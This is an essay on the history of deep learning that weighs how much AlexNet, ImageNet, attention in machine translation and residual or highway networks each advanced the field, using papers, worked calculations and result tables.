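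DanNet won four contests in a row before entries for ImageNet 2012 closed on September 30. Schmidhuber lists them as Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in the spring of 2012, and the detection of dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue on September 10, 2012. (Hsu puts all four in 2011.) In the traffic-sign contest, DanNet got 0.56 percent of the signs wrong, compared with 1.16 percent for people. The next-best program, from LeCun's team, made about three times as many errors.

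The win on Chinese characters is hard to dismiss as small, even though street signs and handwriting are easier to recognize than photographs of arbitrary objects. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained a network on 938,679 handwritten characters in 3,755 classes and cut the best published error from 10.0 to 6.5 percent. ImageNet's contest had about a quarter more training images and far fewer classes. The main difference was image size, since a gray 48 × 48 character contains 2,304 numbers and an AlexNet input contains 65 times as many.

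Graphics cards had also begun to prove useful outside vision. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognize speech, and the results surprised Hinton. According to Understanding AI, he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then wrote to Nvidia asking for a free one, and the company refused. Hsu also writes that the Toronto group's first GPU successes were in speech rather than images.

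At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) had used 16,000 ordinary processor cores instead of GPUs to train a network with a billion connections for three days, as described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. Andrew Ng, who had led the Stanford GPU work, was a co-author. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes large clusters and GPUs as the two main ways to get more computing power for such networks, each with its own engineering problems.

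| Work | Training images | Size in pixels | Labels | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cireşan and colleagues, Chinese characters | 0.9 million | 48 × 48, gray | 3,755 classes | GPUs |
| Ranzato and colleagues | 10 million | 200 × 200 | none | 16,000 processor cores |
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 224 × 224, color | 1,000 classes | two GPUs |

AlexNet and DanNet were not fully independent. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the Swiss work and call their two-GPU layout somewhat similar to Cireşan's. Schmidhuber goes further in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), claiming that Toronto adopted the Swiss networks. But Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for convolutional networks and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs he had helped create. Cireşan's group also used CIFAR-10 as a benchmark. Whatever the Toronto team borrowed, DanNet came first and did not depend on AlexNet,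 which is what matters in judging how much later the breakthrough would have come without AlexNet.

### Did cheap hardware set the date?

The strongest argument that the breakthrough depended on faster hardware is the computing time it required. Training AlexNet would have taken about 11 days on a single GPU. At Cireşan's 60-fold GPU speedup, an ordinary processor would have needed nearly two years. Cireşan and colleagues also estimate that ordinary computers became more than 60,000 times faster between 1991 and 2011. A 1991 PC would therefore have needed about 100,000 years, even with enough memory, and better network design could not have closed a gap that large.

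Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who also worked on ImageNet, tested how much newer methods could do without larger networks. In 2022 he rebuilt and retrained LeCun's 1989 zip-code network. The original run had taken three days on a Sun workstation, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*. Karpathy's was about 3,000 times faster, or roughly a minute and a half. He then added modern techniques, including dropout, random changes to the training images, and a better rule for choosing the size of each training step. These cut the test error by about 60 percent, according to *深度神经网络*, a Chinese-language summary of his post.

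A 60 percent cut is about the difference between a mediocre zip-code reader and a good one, so three decades of ideas did matter. But according to the same summary, datasets and networks grew by a factor of about 100 million over those decades. LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had 60,000 weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, but the two designs are otherwise similar.

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy gives most of the credit for the 2012 breakthrough to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, disks larger and image search possible. He calls the Toronto team's part the "final assembly". Asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, he can't think of any one thing. LeCun (2019) also says in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

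In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern makes the stronger claim that progress had to wait until failed experiments were cheap enough for a student with a gaming card. In gwern's account, existing supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years earlier if somebody had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques took many failed experiments, and nobody would pay to run them on a supercomputer without an earlier success to justify the expense. On this view, discovering backpropagation or convolutions earlier would have changed little.

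The bedroom computer fits gwern's account well. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it, which a laboratory could hardly have done if each run had taken two years. But the account does much better at explaining why the breakthrough did not come in 1995 than why it came in 2012 rather than 2010. Cireşan's program ran only two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, the card Scherer and Behnke had used. An AlexNet-sized run on 2009 cards would therefore have taken perhaps 25 to 40 card-days, or roughly three to five days on one of the eight-GPU machines in Bonn. ImageNet also came out in 2009. So for two or three years before AlexNet, a well-equipped group could have trained a similar network, but none did.

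### Why nobody else entered

The contest's 2012 results show how far most vision researchers were from trying neural networks. The other teams that described their classification systems all used hand-designed features, which are formulas that experts had refined over many years to measure things like edge directions and color statistics. A simpler learning method then sorted the images by those measurements. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group at about this time because it used neural networks and therefore, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

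The groups that did believe in large networks had other priorities. Raina's group and the Google team both trained networks on unlabeled images. Many researchers thought that a deep network starting from random weights would train badly, so they first trained it without labels, one layer at a time. Cireşan's group had argued since 2010 that this step was unnecessary given enough labeled data and computing power, but it had trained its networks to classify small images, such as handwritten characters and traffic signs. Before AlexNet, nobody had entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest.

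DanNet might have worked on ImageNet too. Schmidhuber says that dropout and AlexNet's faster units helped but that neither is really required to win vision contests, and DanNet's own wins support this. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the faster units. Both may be right. A slower network with more overfitting could still have beaten 26.2 percent, since AlexNet beat that figure by a wide margin, but its builders would probably have needed more time.

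The breakthrough depended on a set of photographs that few people had wanted. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had gathered 9,000 images in 101 categories and seen that learning programs improved with more varied data. After moving to Princeton in January 2007, she planned a collection covering some 22,000 kinds of object. A few months into the project, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it.

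Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images for ImageNet. Then she heard of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and using it cut the job to two years. The project strained her budget throughout, according to Understanding AI's account, which draws on Li's memoir. When she published ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. She started the contest to attract attention to it, but the winners of 2010 and 2011 barely improved on existing methods, and she began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

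Events after the contest suggest that the other teams had lacked little except conviction. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found that the vast majority of entries in 2013, when 24 teams took part, used deep convolutional networks. Such a fast switch shows that the hardware and the skills were already widespread. It doesn't show that those teams were about to discover the approach by themselves, because by then they had a paper that explained it and could download Krizhevsky's code for free.

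### How large was the jump?

If AlexNet was far ahead of its time, one might expect a sharp break in the contest's error rates. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured AlexNet's gain in years of progress at the earlier pace. The winning error rate fell 2.4 points, from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. At that pace, it would have reached 23.4 percent in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4 percent was 7 points lower, equal to about three extra years of progress.

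A straight line is a poor model for error rates because going from 50 to 49 percent is much easier than going from 2 to 1. AI Impacts therefore also measured the trend in the logarithm of the error, which treats each halving as an equal step, and in one divided by the error. These gave jumps of four and six years. None of the jumps reached the ten years AI Impacts was looking for.

The earlier trend consists of only two data points, and AI Impacts itself says that its shape is entirely ambiguous. If the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point better, the same straight-line method would have put the jump at about a year and a half instead of three years. If the winner had scored one percentage point worse, it would have been more than six years.

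Even a long and steady record would not have shown how long the breakthrough would have been delayed without AlexNet. The trend describes the progress of hand-designed features, so a jump of three to six years estimates how long those methods would have needed to catch up with AlexNet. Their progress was slow, as the runner-up of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011. But a rival convolutional network would have departed from the trend just as abruptly, and it might have arrived within a year.

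### If AlexNet or ImageNet had been missing

If the Toronto team had trained AlexNet but missed the contest deadline, the demonstration would have come about two months later. The paper they presented that December reported its main results on images from the 2010 contest, where AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0 percent, against 25.7 percent for the best published method. Adoption might have slipped by a little more, since LeCun could not have told vision researchers at the October workshop that this was proof.

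If Krizhevsky had turned down Sutskever's proposal in 2011 and AlexNet had never existed, at least three other groups could plausibly have produced a replacement: Cireşan's, LeCun's, and Ng's at Stanford and Google. If each had a one-in-three chance of producing a convincing ImageNet network in time for each year's contest, the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, and the average wait would be 1.4 years. With a one-in-five chance each, the average wait would be about two years.

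Those chances are guesses, and the calculation treats the groups as independent, although they read each other's papers. One in three may be too low given Cireşan's unbroken run of victories, or too high given that none of the three groups had entered a deep network in the first three contests. A delay of one to two years seems a fair estimate for both demonstration and adoption, if the replacement won by a similar margin. Removing Hinton's whole laboratory would also remove dropout and the early speech results, and might add another year.

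ImageNet would have been harder to replace. Hinton's team later called it the essential missing ingredient, and the other large collection of labeled photographs they mention, LabelMe, had only hundreds of thousands of images. Without Li, someone else would have needed a reason to build a similar dataset, most likely that GPU networks had run out of hard problems on small ones. That was beginning to happen by early 2012, when Cireşan and colleagues came close to human accuracy on handwritten digits. If labeling had then taken two years, as it did for Li, and tuning a network one, as it did for Krizhevsky, the demonstration would have come in early 2015, a little over two years late.

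That assumes someone drew the right conclusion at once. Li's experience suggests that many would not have, and another two years of doubt could easily have followed. But a company could have shortened the wait by labeling its own photographs, since Google already had the computers and had downloaded 10 million images for its experiment with unlabeled data. Two to four years is a reasonable estimate of the delay for image recognition, about twice the delay from losing AlexNet. The delay for deep learning as a whole would have been shorter, because speech recognition did not depend on ImageNet and was already giving people a reason to buy graphics cards.

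## Attention in machine translation, 2014

By 2014 a few groups were using graphics cards to train neural networks that translated whole sentences on their own. The usual design joined two recurrent networks. The *encoder* read the source sentence word by word and produced a *vector*, a list of numbers. The *decoder* then wrote the translation from that vector. The vector had the same length for every sentence, so a 5-word sentence and a 50-word sentence both had to fit into, say, 1,000 numbers.

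In Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal laboratory worked on such networks, compares this to reading a whole book in French and then writing the English version from memory. The networks lost details. Given a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, one network translated the first half well but rendered the ending, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital", as "based on his state of health".

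That example comes from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio put online in September 2014. In their remedy, called *attention*, the encoder kept a separate vector for every source word, and the decoder used all of these vectors each time it produced a word.

### How attention works

The encoder reads the sentence once forward and once backward, so its vector for source word j, hⱼ, describes that word together with its surroundings. Just before the decoder writes its i-th word, its internal state is sᵢ₋₁. It then takes three steps:

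1. It gives each source word a score, eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ), where a is a small neural network that learns along with the rest.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ). This formula is the *softmax*.
3. It takes the weighted average of the vectors, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, and uses it to choose the next word.

Suppose the decoder is translating "the red car" as "la voiture rouge" and has just written "la". The next word should come from "car". With invented scores, and vectors of only two numbers, the calculation might go like this:

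| Source word | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| red | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| car | (4, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The weighted average is (3.42, 1.07), close to the vector for "car". For the next word, "rouge", the decoder computes new scores. If these are 0, 3 and 1, the average becomes (0.50, 1.80), close to the vector for "red".

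With the softmax, a slight change in a word's score changes its weight. Raising the score for "car" from 3 to 3.1, for example, raises its weight from 0.844 to 0.857, so backpropagation can be used to work out which way to move the score. Picking only the word with the highest score would be simpler, but a slight change in a score would then usually change nothing, and the slopes would be zero, as they were with the on-or-off neurons of the 1960s.

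Attention requires a score for every pair of source and output words, or 1,600 scores when both sentences have 40 words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this much computation was acceptable for translation but might be an obstacle in other tasks.

### What it did for translation

The Montreal team trained networks with and without attention on English and French text, each for about five days on a single GPU. They tested the networks on 3,003 news sentences using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

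| Longest training sentence | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

Attention added about eight or nine points, and the network with attention that was trained only on short sentences beat the network without attention that was trained on longer ones. Each training step took longer with attention, so in the 50-word comparison the network with attention had gone through its training text only 2.2 times, against 4.5 for the other.

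Without attention, scores fell sharply as sentences got longer, but the network with attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. This suggests that the fixed vector caused the decline, though the comparison is imperfect because the encoder without attention read the sentence only forward.

More training on a single GPU raised the best network's score to 28.45. Moses, a mature, standard system that translated phrase by phrase, still scored 33.30, partly because the network's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63.

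### The two designs of October

On 15 October 2014, Weston, Chopra and Bordes at Facebook released *Memory Networks*, which described a network for answering questions about stories and stored facts. They thought a recurrent network's internal state was too small to hold such material, so they kept every sentence in a separate slot.

In one story, Joe picks up some milk, travels to the office and leaves the milk there. To answer where the milk is, the network scores every stored sentence against the question and selects the best match, "Joe left the milk". It then scores the sentences again, against both the question and that first match, and selects the one about Joe travelling to the office. On the hardest stories, the network got 0.6 percent of the answers wrong, compared with 83 percent for an ordinary recurrent network.

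The scoring resembles the Montreal team's first step, but the network used no softmax and took no average. Because it picked only the highest-scoring sentence, it could not learn which sentences to pick by backpropagation alone, and the training stories needed labels marking the relevant ones. A later version, *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), removed the need for these labels by making the choice soft, as *Working Memory Networks* (2018) recounts. In the 2015 paper, the team called its memory analogous to Montreal's attention.

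Later in October, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of Google DeepMind released *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). They wanted a network that could learn simple programs, such as copying or sorting a list, from examples of inputs and outputs, so they gave it a separate memory, rather like a computer's. To read from the memory, the network compares a vector with every row, applies a softmax to the similarities, and uses the resulting weights to average the rows. This is the Montreal operation with a different scoring formula. The rest of the design is quite different, since the network can also erase and write to the memory, and can move from one row to the next regardless of their contents.

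*Neural Turing Machines* contained the same operation, and *Memory Networks* contained about a third of it. Neither paper proves that its team developed its design independently. The first version of *Memory Networks* cites the Montreal paper, and the December revision of *Neural Turing Machines* lists it as a precursor. Still, if the Facebook team had borrowed from Montreal, it would probably have used the softmax, which would have removed the need for the labels. DeepMind's case is harder to judge because a system with so many parts was probably well under way by September, but the team could have changed one formula quickly after that.

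### A common source in handwriting

Alex Graves, first author on *Neural Turing Machines*, had published something similar in August 2013. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, he trained a network to produce handwriting for a given text. A pen trace has on average 25 times as many points as the text has letters, so the network has to keep track of which letter it is writing.

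Graves first tried his own *RNN transducer*, a network for pairs of sequences whose alignment is unknown, but the early results were discouraging. He replaced it with a "soft window" that slides along the text. At each step the network receives a weighted sum of the letters, with the most weight on those near the window's center. The network learns by backpropagation how far to slide the window and how wide to make it.

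Graves's method already makes a learned, soft selection from the input. But its weights depend on a letter's position, not on which letter it is, and need not add up to 1. Its window can only move forward, which suits handwriting. To translate "the red car" as "la voiture rouge", however, the window would have to move to "car", the third word, and then back to "red". Bahdanau and colleagues call Graves's method "a similar approach" but identify the forward-only movement as a severe limitation for translation.

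Someone with only the 2013 paper could have programmed the soft window but would still have had to think of scoring words by their content. That step is fairly small, and researchers in Montreal and at DeepMind both took it within about 14 months. The later discoveries may have been independent of each other while sharing a source, as with the two results on prime gaps in 2013. If so, Graves's absence might have delayed attention more than Bahdanau's, because it would have removed both the soft window and the Neural Turing Machine.

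### Bahdanau's letter

In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy published a letter from Bahdanau about how the idea of attention arose. Bahdanau had joined Bengio's laboratory as an intern and was looking for a way to avoid the fixed vector. His first plan, inspired by Graves's transducer, had two cursors, one moving through each sentence. It was too complicated to finish during the internship. A simpler version, in which the cursors moved in step, worked but was inelegant.

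Dzmitry Bahdanau thought of letting the decoder learn where to put a cursor in the source sentence. He remembered translation exercises from his school English lessons, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. The softmax version worked on the first attempt. The team hurried to publish because it knew that Ilya Sutskever and others at Google were ahead with a much larger translation network that ran on eight GPUs.

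Bahdanau also wrote that Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines had not influenced the idea of attention, and that it was bound to come once GPUs were good enough.

Bahdanau's recollection, written ten years later, contains a small error. He recalled that Bengio had added the word "attention" to the conclusion, but Turing Post found it on the fourth page instead. The October papers can be ruled out as influences without relying on his memory, because Montreal published first. Older influences are harder to rule out. Bengio says the laboratory knew of a 2010 paper by Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton on networks that attend to parts of an image, and he traces his own insight to the way people translate.

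Bahdanau's belief that others would soon have found attention is an opinion about researchers whose unpublished work he had not seen. It deserves some weight because it makes his own contribution look smaller, and people more often err by overstating theirs. The competition from Google supports his view less than it seems to. Sutskever's team was ahead in translation, and its network had nearly matched the best phrase-based systems while using a single fixed vector. With eight GPUs, the team could make that vector larger, so it had less reason to look for an alternative. The race explains why the Montreal paper appeared in September, but it is not evidence that Google was about to find attention.

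The timing is better evidence that attention would have come anyway. Bahdanau and colleagues describe translation by a single neural network as an approach first proposed that year. If that is roughly right, they solved the fixed-vector problem within months of its appearance, and DeepMind published the same operation for another purpose a few weeks later. In that case, the limiting factors were GPUs, as Bahdanau says, and the lack of a translation network good enough to be worth fixing. DeepMind's paper had no translation result, so without the Montreal group's work someone would still have had to try the operation on sentences.

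### Fast weights

Schmidhuber dates the idea of attention to 1991. Andreas Maier reports in *Five Months in Munich* that Schmidhuber, in a June 2026 essay, called his networks of March 1991 the first kind of Transformer, the type of network that a Google team built from attention alone in 2017.

The weights of an ordinary network stay the same once training is over. Schmidhuber used two networks, a slow one and a fast one. The slow network learns by gradient descent to change the fast network's weights while the input is coming in, so that these *fast weights* serve as a short-term memory. In the version that matters here, the slow network produces two vectors for each item, now known as a key, k, and a value, v. It multiplies every number in v by every number in k and adds the resulting table to the fast weights, W ← W + vkᵀ. To look something up, the network multiplies W by another vector,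 the query q:

Wq = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Σⱼ (kⱼ·q) vⱼ

The *dot product* kⱼ·q multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The lookup weights each stored value by this product, which measures how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax. If the dot products for "the", "red" and "car" are 0, 1 and 3, and the values are the vectors in the table above, the lookup gives 1 × (0, 2) + 3 × (4, 1) = (12, 5). Dividing by the sum of the scores, 4, gives (3, 1.25), whereas the softmax gave (3.42, 1.07).

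*Linear attention* removes the softmax from a Transformer's attention, or replaces it with a function that splits into a part for the key and a part for the query. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that this is the same calculation as with fast weights, apart from the division that makes the attention weights add up to 1. The 1991 version of fast weights differed in small ways, such as using the input itself as the query.

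The equivalence does not hold for attention with a softmax. Ordinary attention stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text. Fast weights add everything into one table of fixed size, and Schlag and colleagues show that with keys of d numbers, the table can hold at most d items before they interfere. The Montreal team had set out to get rid of a fixed-size memory. Keys of 1,000 numbers would have left ample room for a sentence, though, so this limit alone would not have ruled out fast weights for translation. The Montreal model also computed its scores with a small neural network instead of a dot product.

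Schmidhuber's *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) illustrates its method with two modest experiments on sequences with unknown time delays. Turing Post points out that the paper never uses the word "attention", although Schmidhuber wrote of "internal spotlights of attention" in a follow-up a year later. The missing word matters little, because a competent reader could have programmed linear attention from the equations in the early papers. Crediting them with it therefore does not read a later discovery into vague hints. But that reader would still have had to invent softmax weighting and the separate storage of every word.

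Bahdanau's account rules out any influence from fast weights. The Facebook team did discuss Schmidhuber's 1992 paper in the final version of *Memory Networks*, as one of several early attempts at a network with a memory. According to *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, networks that use this kind of table as a memory have since become an established family in language modeling. Without the 1991 work, the idea of linear attention would probably not have appeared until about 2018, when other researchers began deriving it from the Transformer. Softmax attention would most likely still have appeared in September 2014.

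## Residual connections and very deep networks, 2015

Schmidhuber also traces *residual connections* to Munich in 1991. A residual connection, or *shortcut*, carries the input of one or more layers around them and adds it to their output. The leading image-recognition networks of early 2015 had 16 to 30 layers, and by the end of the year shortcuts had made it practical to train networks with more than 100. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber, at IDSIA in Switzerland, released one version, *highway networks*, in May. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft released another, *ResNet*, in December, after winning that year's ImageNet contest with it.

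### Why plain deep networks trained badly

Backpropagation multiplies slopes as it works backward through the layers. If every layer has a slope of 0.5, the slope that reaches the bottom of a 50-layer network is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, and the weights there hardly change. With a slope of 1.5 per layer, the product is about 640 million, and a single training step changes the weights far too much. These are the *vanishing* and *exploding gradient* problems.

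By early 2015 researchers had two partial remedies. *Initialization* schemes chose the random starting weights so that signals kept roughly the same size from layer to layer. *Batch normalization* recentered and rescaled each unit's summed input during training, using its average and spread over the current batch of examples. With these, networks of a few dozen layers could at least start to learn.

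Networks still got worse beyond a certain depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used both remedies to train plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. With one guess per image, the 18-layer network got 27.94 percent wrong and the 34-layer network 28.54 percent. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so overfitting can't explain the result. A better solution existed, since the deeper network could have copied the 18 layers and used the other 16 to pass their input along unchanged. Training didn't find anything as good, even with three times as many steps.

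Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, because they had checked the gradients and found them a healthy size. They guessed that very deep plain networks might learn extremely slowly, but left the question open.

### Adding the input back

With a shortcut, a block of layers computes y = x + F(x), where F is the function its layers compute. To pass its input along unchanged, the block only needs F(x) = 0, which training can reach by shrinking the weights. Without the shortcut, the layers would have to reproduce their input exactly, which is much harder to learn.

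The shortcut also changes the slopes. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x). Suppose that three blocks in a row have F′ equal to 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3:

- without shortcuts, the product is 0.1 × (−0.2) × 0.3 = −0.006
- with shortcuts, it is 1.1 × 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.144

Multiplying out the second product gives 1 plus several smaller terms. The 1 corresponds to the path that skips every block, so part of the error signal reaches the bottom of the network at full strength however many blocks there are.

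When the Microsoft team added shortcuts to its two networks, the 18-layer error hardly changed, at 27.88 percent, but the 34-layer error fell to 25.03 percent. The shortcuts added no weights, so extra weights can't explain the improvement. The plain network's gradients had been healthy, so the shortcuts probably helped more by making it easy to pass an input along than by improving the gradients. The effect on gradients matters more at greater depths.

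Blocks with shortcuts also seem to work differently from ordinary layers. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggest that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate and the later ones refine it. They cite experiments in which deleting almost any single layer from a trained residual network did little harm. Deleting one from a 15-layer plain network raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90 percent, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

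### Highway networks and ResNet in one notation

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, give a general formula that covers both designs:

y = T(x) · H(x) + C(x) · x

H(x) is the new value the layer computes. The *gates* T and C control how much of the new value and how much of the old input go into the output. In a highway network, T is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute from x, separately for each unit, and C is 1 − T. In ResNet, both gates are fixed at 1, so y = H(x) + x.

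For example, if the input x is 4, the transformed value H(x) is 10 and the gate T is 0.25, the highway layer outputs 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. A ResNet block gets the same output by learning to add 1.5 to the input. The highway team started its gates nearly closed, so an untrained network mostly copied its input from layer to layer.

The highway papers were mainly about whether deep networks could be trained at all. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, a longer paper from July 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber trained networks of 10 to 100 layers on handwritten digits, trying 100 random combinations of training settings for each kind of network. Plain networks did well at 10 and 20 layers and badly at 50 and 100. The 100-layer highway network's final training loss was less than a hundredth of that of a plain network of the same size. The May paper had reported an unfinished run in which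 a 900-layer highway network was training without any sign of trouble.

On CIFAR-10, both teams reported test errors:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 19 | 2.3 million | 7.54% |
| Highway | 32 | 1.25 million | 8.80% |
| ResNet | 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| ResNet | 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| ResNet | 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 32-layer ResNet matched the best of these highway networks with a fifth of the weights. Some of that advantage may have come from batch normalization, which the highway team did not use. But ResNets also became more accurate with depth up to 110 layers, an improvement the highway results did not show. The 1,202-layer ResNet trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than the 110-layer one, probably because it was far too large for a training set of 50,000 small photographs.

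The ImageNet results drew more attention. A single 152-layer ResNet had a top-5 error of 4.49 percent on the validation images, lower than any previous combination of networks had achieved on the test images. A combination of six ResNets won the contest with an error of 3.57 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for the best earlier result.

### The argument over the gates

If gates do real harm, removing them was a discovery in its own right. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried to show that they do in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. They replaced the plain shortcuts in the 110-layer, 54-block network with other kinds. The error was 6.61 percent with plain shortcuts (the median of five runs) and at best 8.70 percent with highway-style gates. For many starting values of the gates, the network failed to learn properly.

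Their explanation is that any factor applied to the shortcut is applied again at every block. If each gate starts half open, the direct route carries 0.5⁵⁴ of the signal, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. With the best starting value they found, about 87 percent gets through all 54 blocks, but this requires T to be near 0.0025, so each block contributes almost nothing of its own at first. When they kept that starting value but gated only the shortcut, leaving the block's own output alone, the error fell to 6.91 percent.

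They also improved the plain design. The original ResNet replaced negative numbers with zero after each addition, which interfered with the direct route. Moving that step inside the block let them train a 1,001-layer network to an error of 4.62 percent.

Greff and colleagues replied that the test had put the gates at a disadvantage, because the Microsoft team's gates used only one position in the image at a time, while the original highway gates used the same patch as the rest of the layer. Greff's team trained 50-layer residual and highway networks on ImageNet, with batch normalization and about the same number of weights. ResNet's top-5 error was 7.17 percent, and the two highway versions had errors of 7.53 and 7.29 percent. The gap between 7.17 and 7.29 is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and the gates needed no special tuning. In a small language model, gated layers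 did clearly better than plain shortcuts.

Each team was defending its own design, but the two results don't really contradict each other, because weak gates can do harm in a 110-layer network while stronger gates do almost none in a 50-layer network. The 50-layer result matters more to the question of delay, because it means that a field with highway networks and batch normalization already had nearly everything it needed to match ResNet at a useful depth.

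### The older line

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so backpropagating through a 100-step sequence is like going back through 100 layers. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, ran into vanishing gradients in recurrent networks long before anyone wanted to build networks with 100 separate layers. His thesis of 15 June 1991, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, diagnosed the problem and, by Maier's account, also proposed the solution, a connection from a unit to itself with a weight of exactly 1.

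Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built this into *LSTM*, or long short-term memory, a recurrent network that they described in a 1995 report and a 1997 article. Its memory cell adds new information to what it already holds:

new memory = old memory + gated input

In the original LSTM, the slope of the new memory with respect to the old is 1, and it is still 1 after 100 steps. If the memory kept only nine tenths of its value at each step, the slope would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A 1999 version added a gate on the old memory as well. Replacing that version's time steps with layers, each with its own weights, essentially gives a highway network. The highway team says LSTM inspired its gates and how it set their starting values.

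Shortcuts in feedforward networks, which pass data from layer to layer without loops, are old too. He and colleagues cite textbooks from the 1990s that describe a direct link from a network's input to its output, and the Wikipedia article *Residual neural network* mentions an early language model with "direct connections". These links have a weaker claim to being the same discovery. A single link around a whole network bypasses the layers in between, but training those layers still involves multiplying their slopes together. A reader who programmed such a link would not have been able to train 100 layers, but could have done so with the general formula in the highway papers, which becomes ResNet when both gates are set to 1.

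The case of LSTM is harder to judge. A reader of the 1997 article would have had to see that layers could take the place of time steps, and nobody published a highway network for another 18 years. But few people had reason to look for one, because hardly anyone was held back by being unable to train 50 layers until GPUs and ImageNet made networks of about 20 worthwhile. The July highway paper mentions that another team had since proposed a similar model, also inspired by LSTM. That makes three designs in one year, which suggests that what had been missing was a need for depth and the computing power to use it.

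### Who deserves the credit, and was ResNet independent?

Schmidhuber wrote *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) because a paper on residual learning had become the most cited scientific article of the century. His report gives a timeline of the method's development. As Maier describes the argument from the 2026 essay, the line runs from Hochreiter's thesis through LSTM and highway networks to ResNet, 24 years later. Schmidhuber thinks inventors should get credit for inventing a method and popularizers for popularizing it.

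The Microsoft paper itself makes the case for ResNet. Its shortcuts need no extra weights and always stay open, and highway networks had not shown better accuracy at extreme depths. On this view, the contribution that counted was removing the gates and demonstrating the gain on ImageNet. The argument is strong for dating the demonstration but weak for dating the idea. Tim Dettmers (2017), a deep learning researcher, argues that someone who had every idea in the field but could neither communicate nor write code would deserve no credit. The highway team had published its equations and put its code online, so the same reasoning supports its claim to credit.

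It is harder to say how independent ResNet was. Kaiming He and colleagues cite both highway papers and call the work "concurrent" with their own, although the first had appeared seven months earlier. He and his coauthor Jian Sun had noticed in a paper of December 2014 that adding layers could make training worse, so they did not need the Swiss team to point out the problem. The ResNet paper also reasons differently, from the difficulty of learning to pass an input along, and compares its approach to methods for solving differential equations that work on the remaining error. But the team could have read the May paper before settling on their design, and their own paper does not rule that out. ResNet is therefore uncertain evidence that two teams would have found shortcuts separately. Highway networks did not depend on ResNet, because they came first, as DanNet came before AlexNet.

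### Could the field have done without shortcuts?

Initialization and batch normalization were the obvious substitutes for residual connections in 2015, but they were not enough by themselves. The 34-layer plain network had both and still trained poorly. Other researchers trained deep, thin networks in two stages, with guidance from a shallower network. This worked at 19 layers, but a highway network of the same depth had a lower error and needed only one stage.

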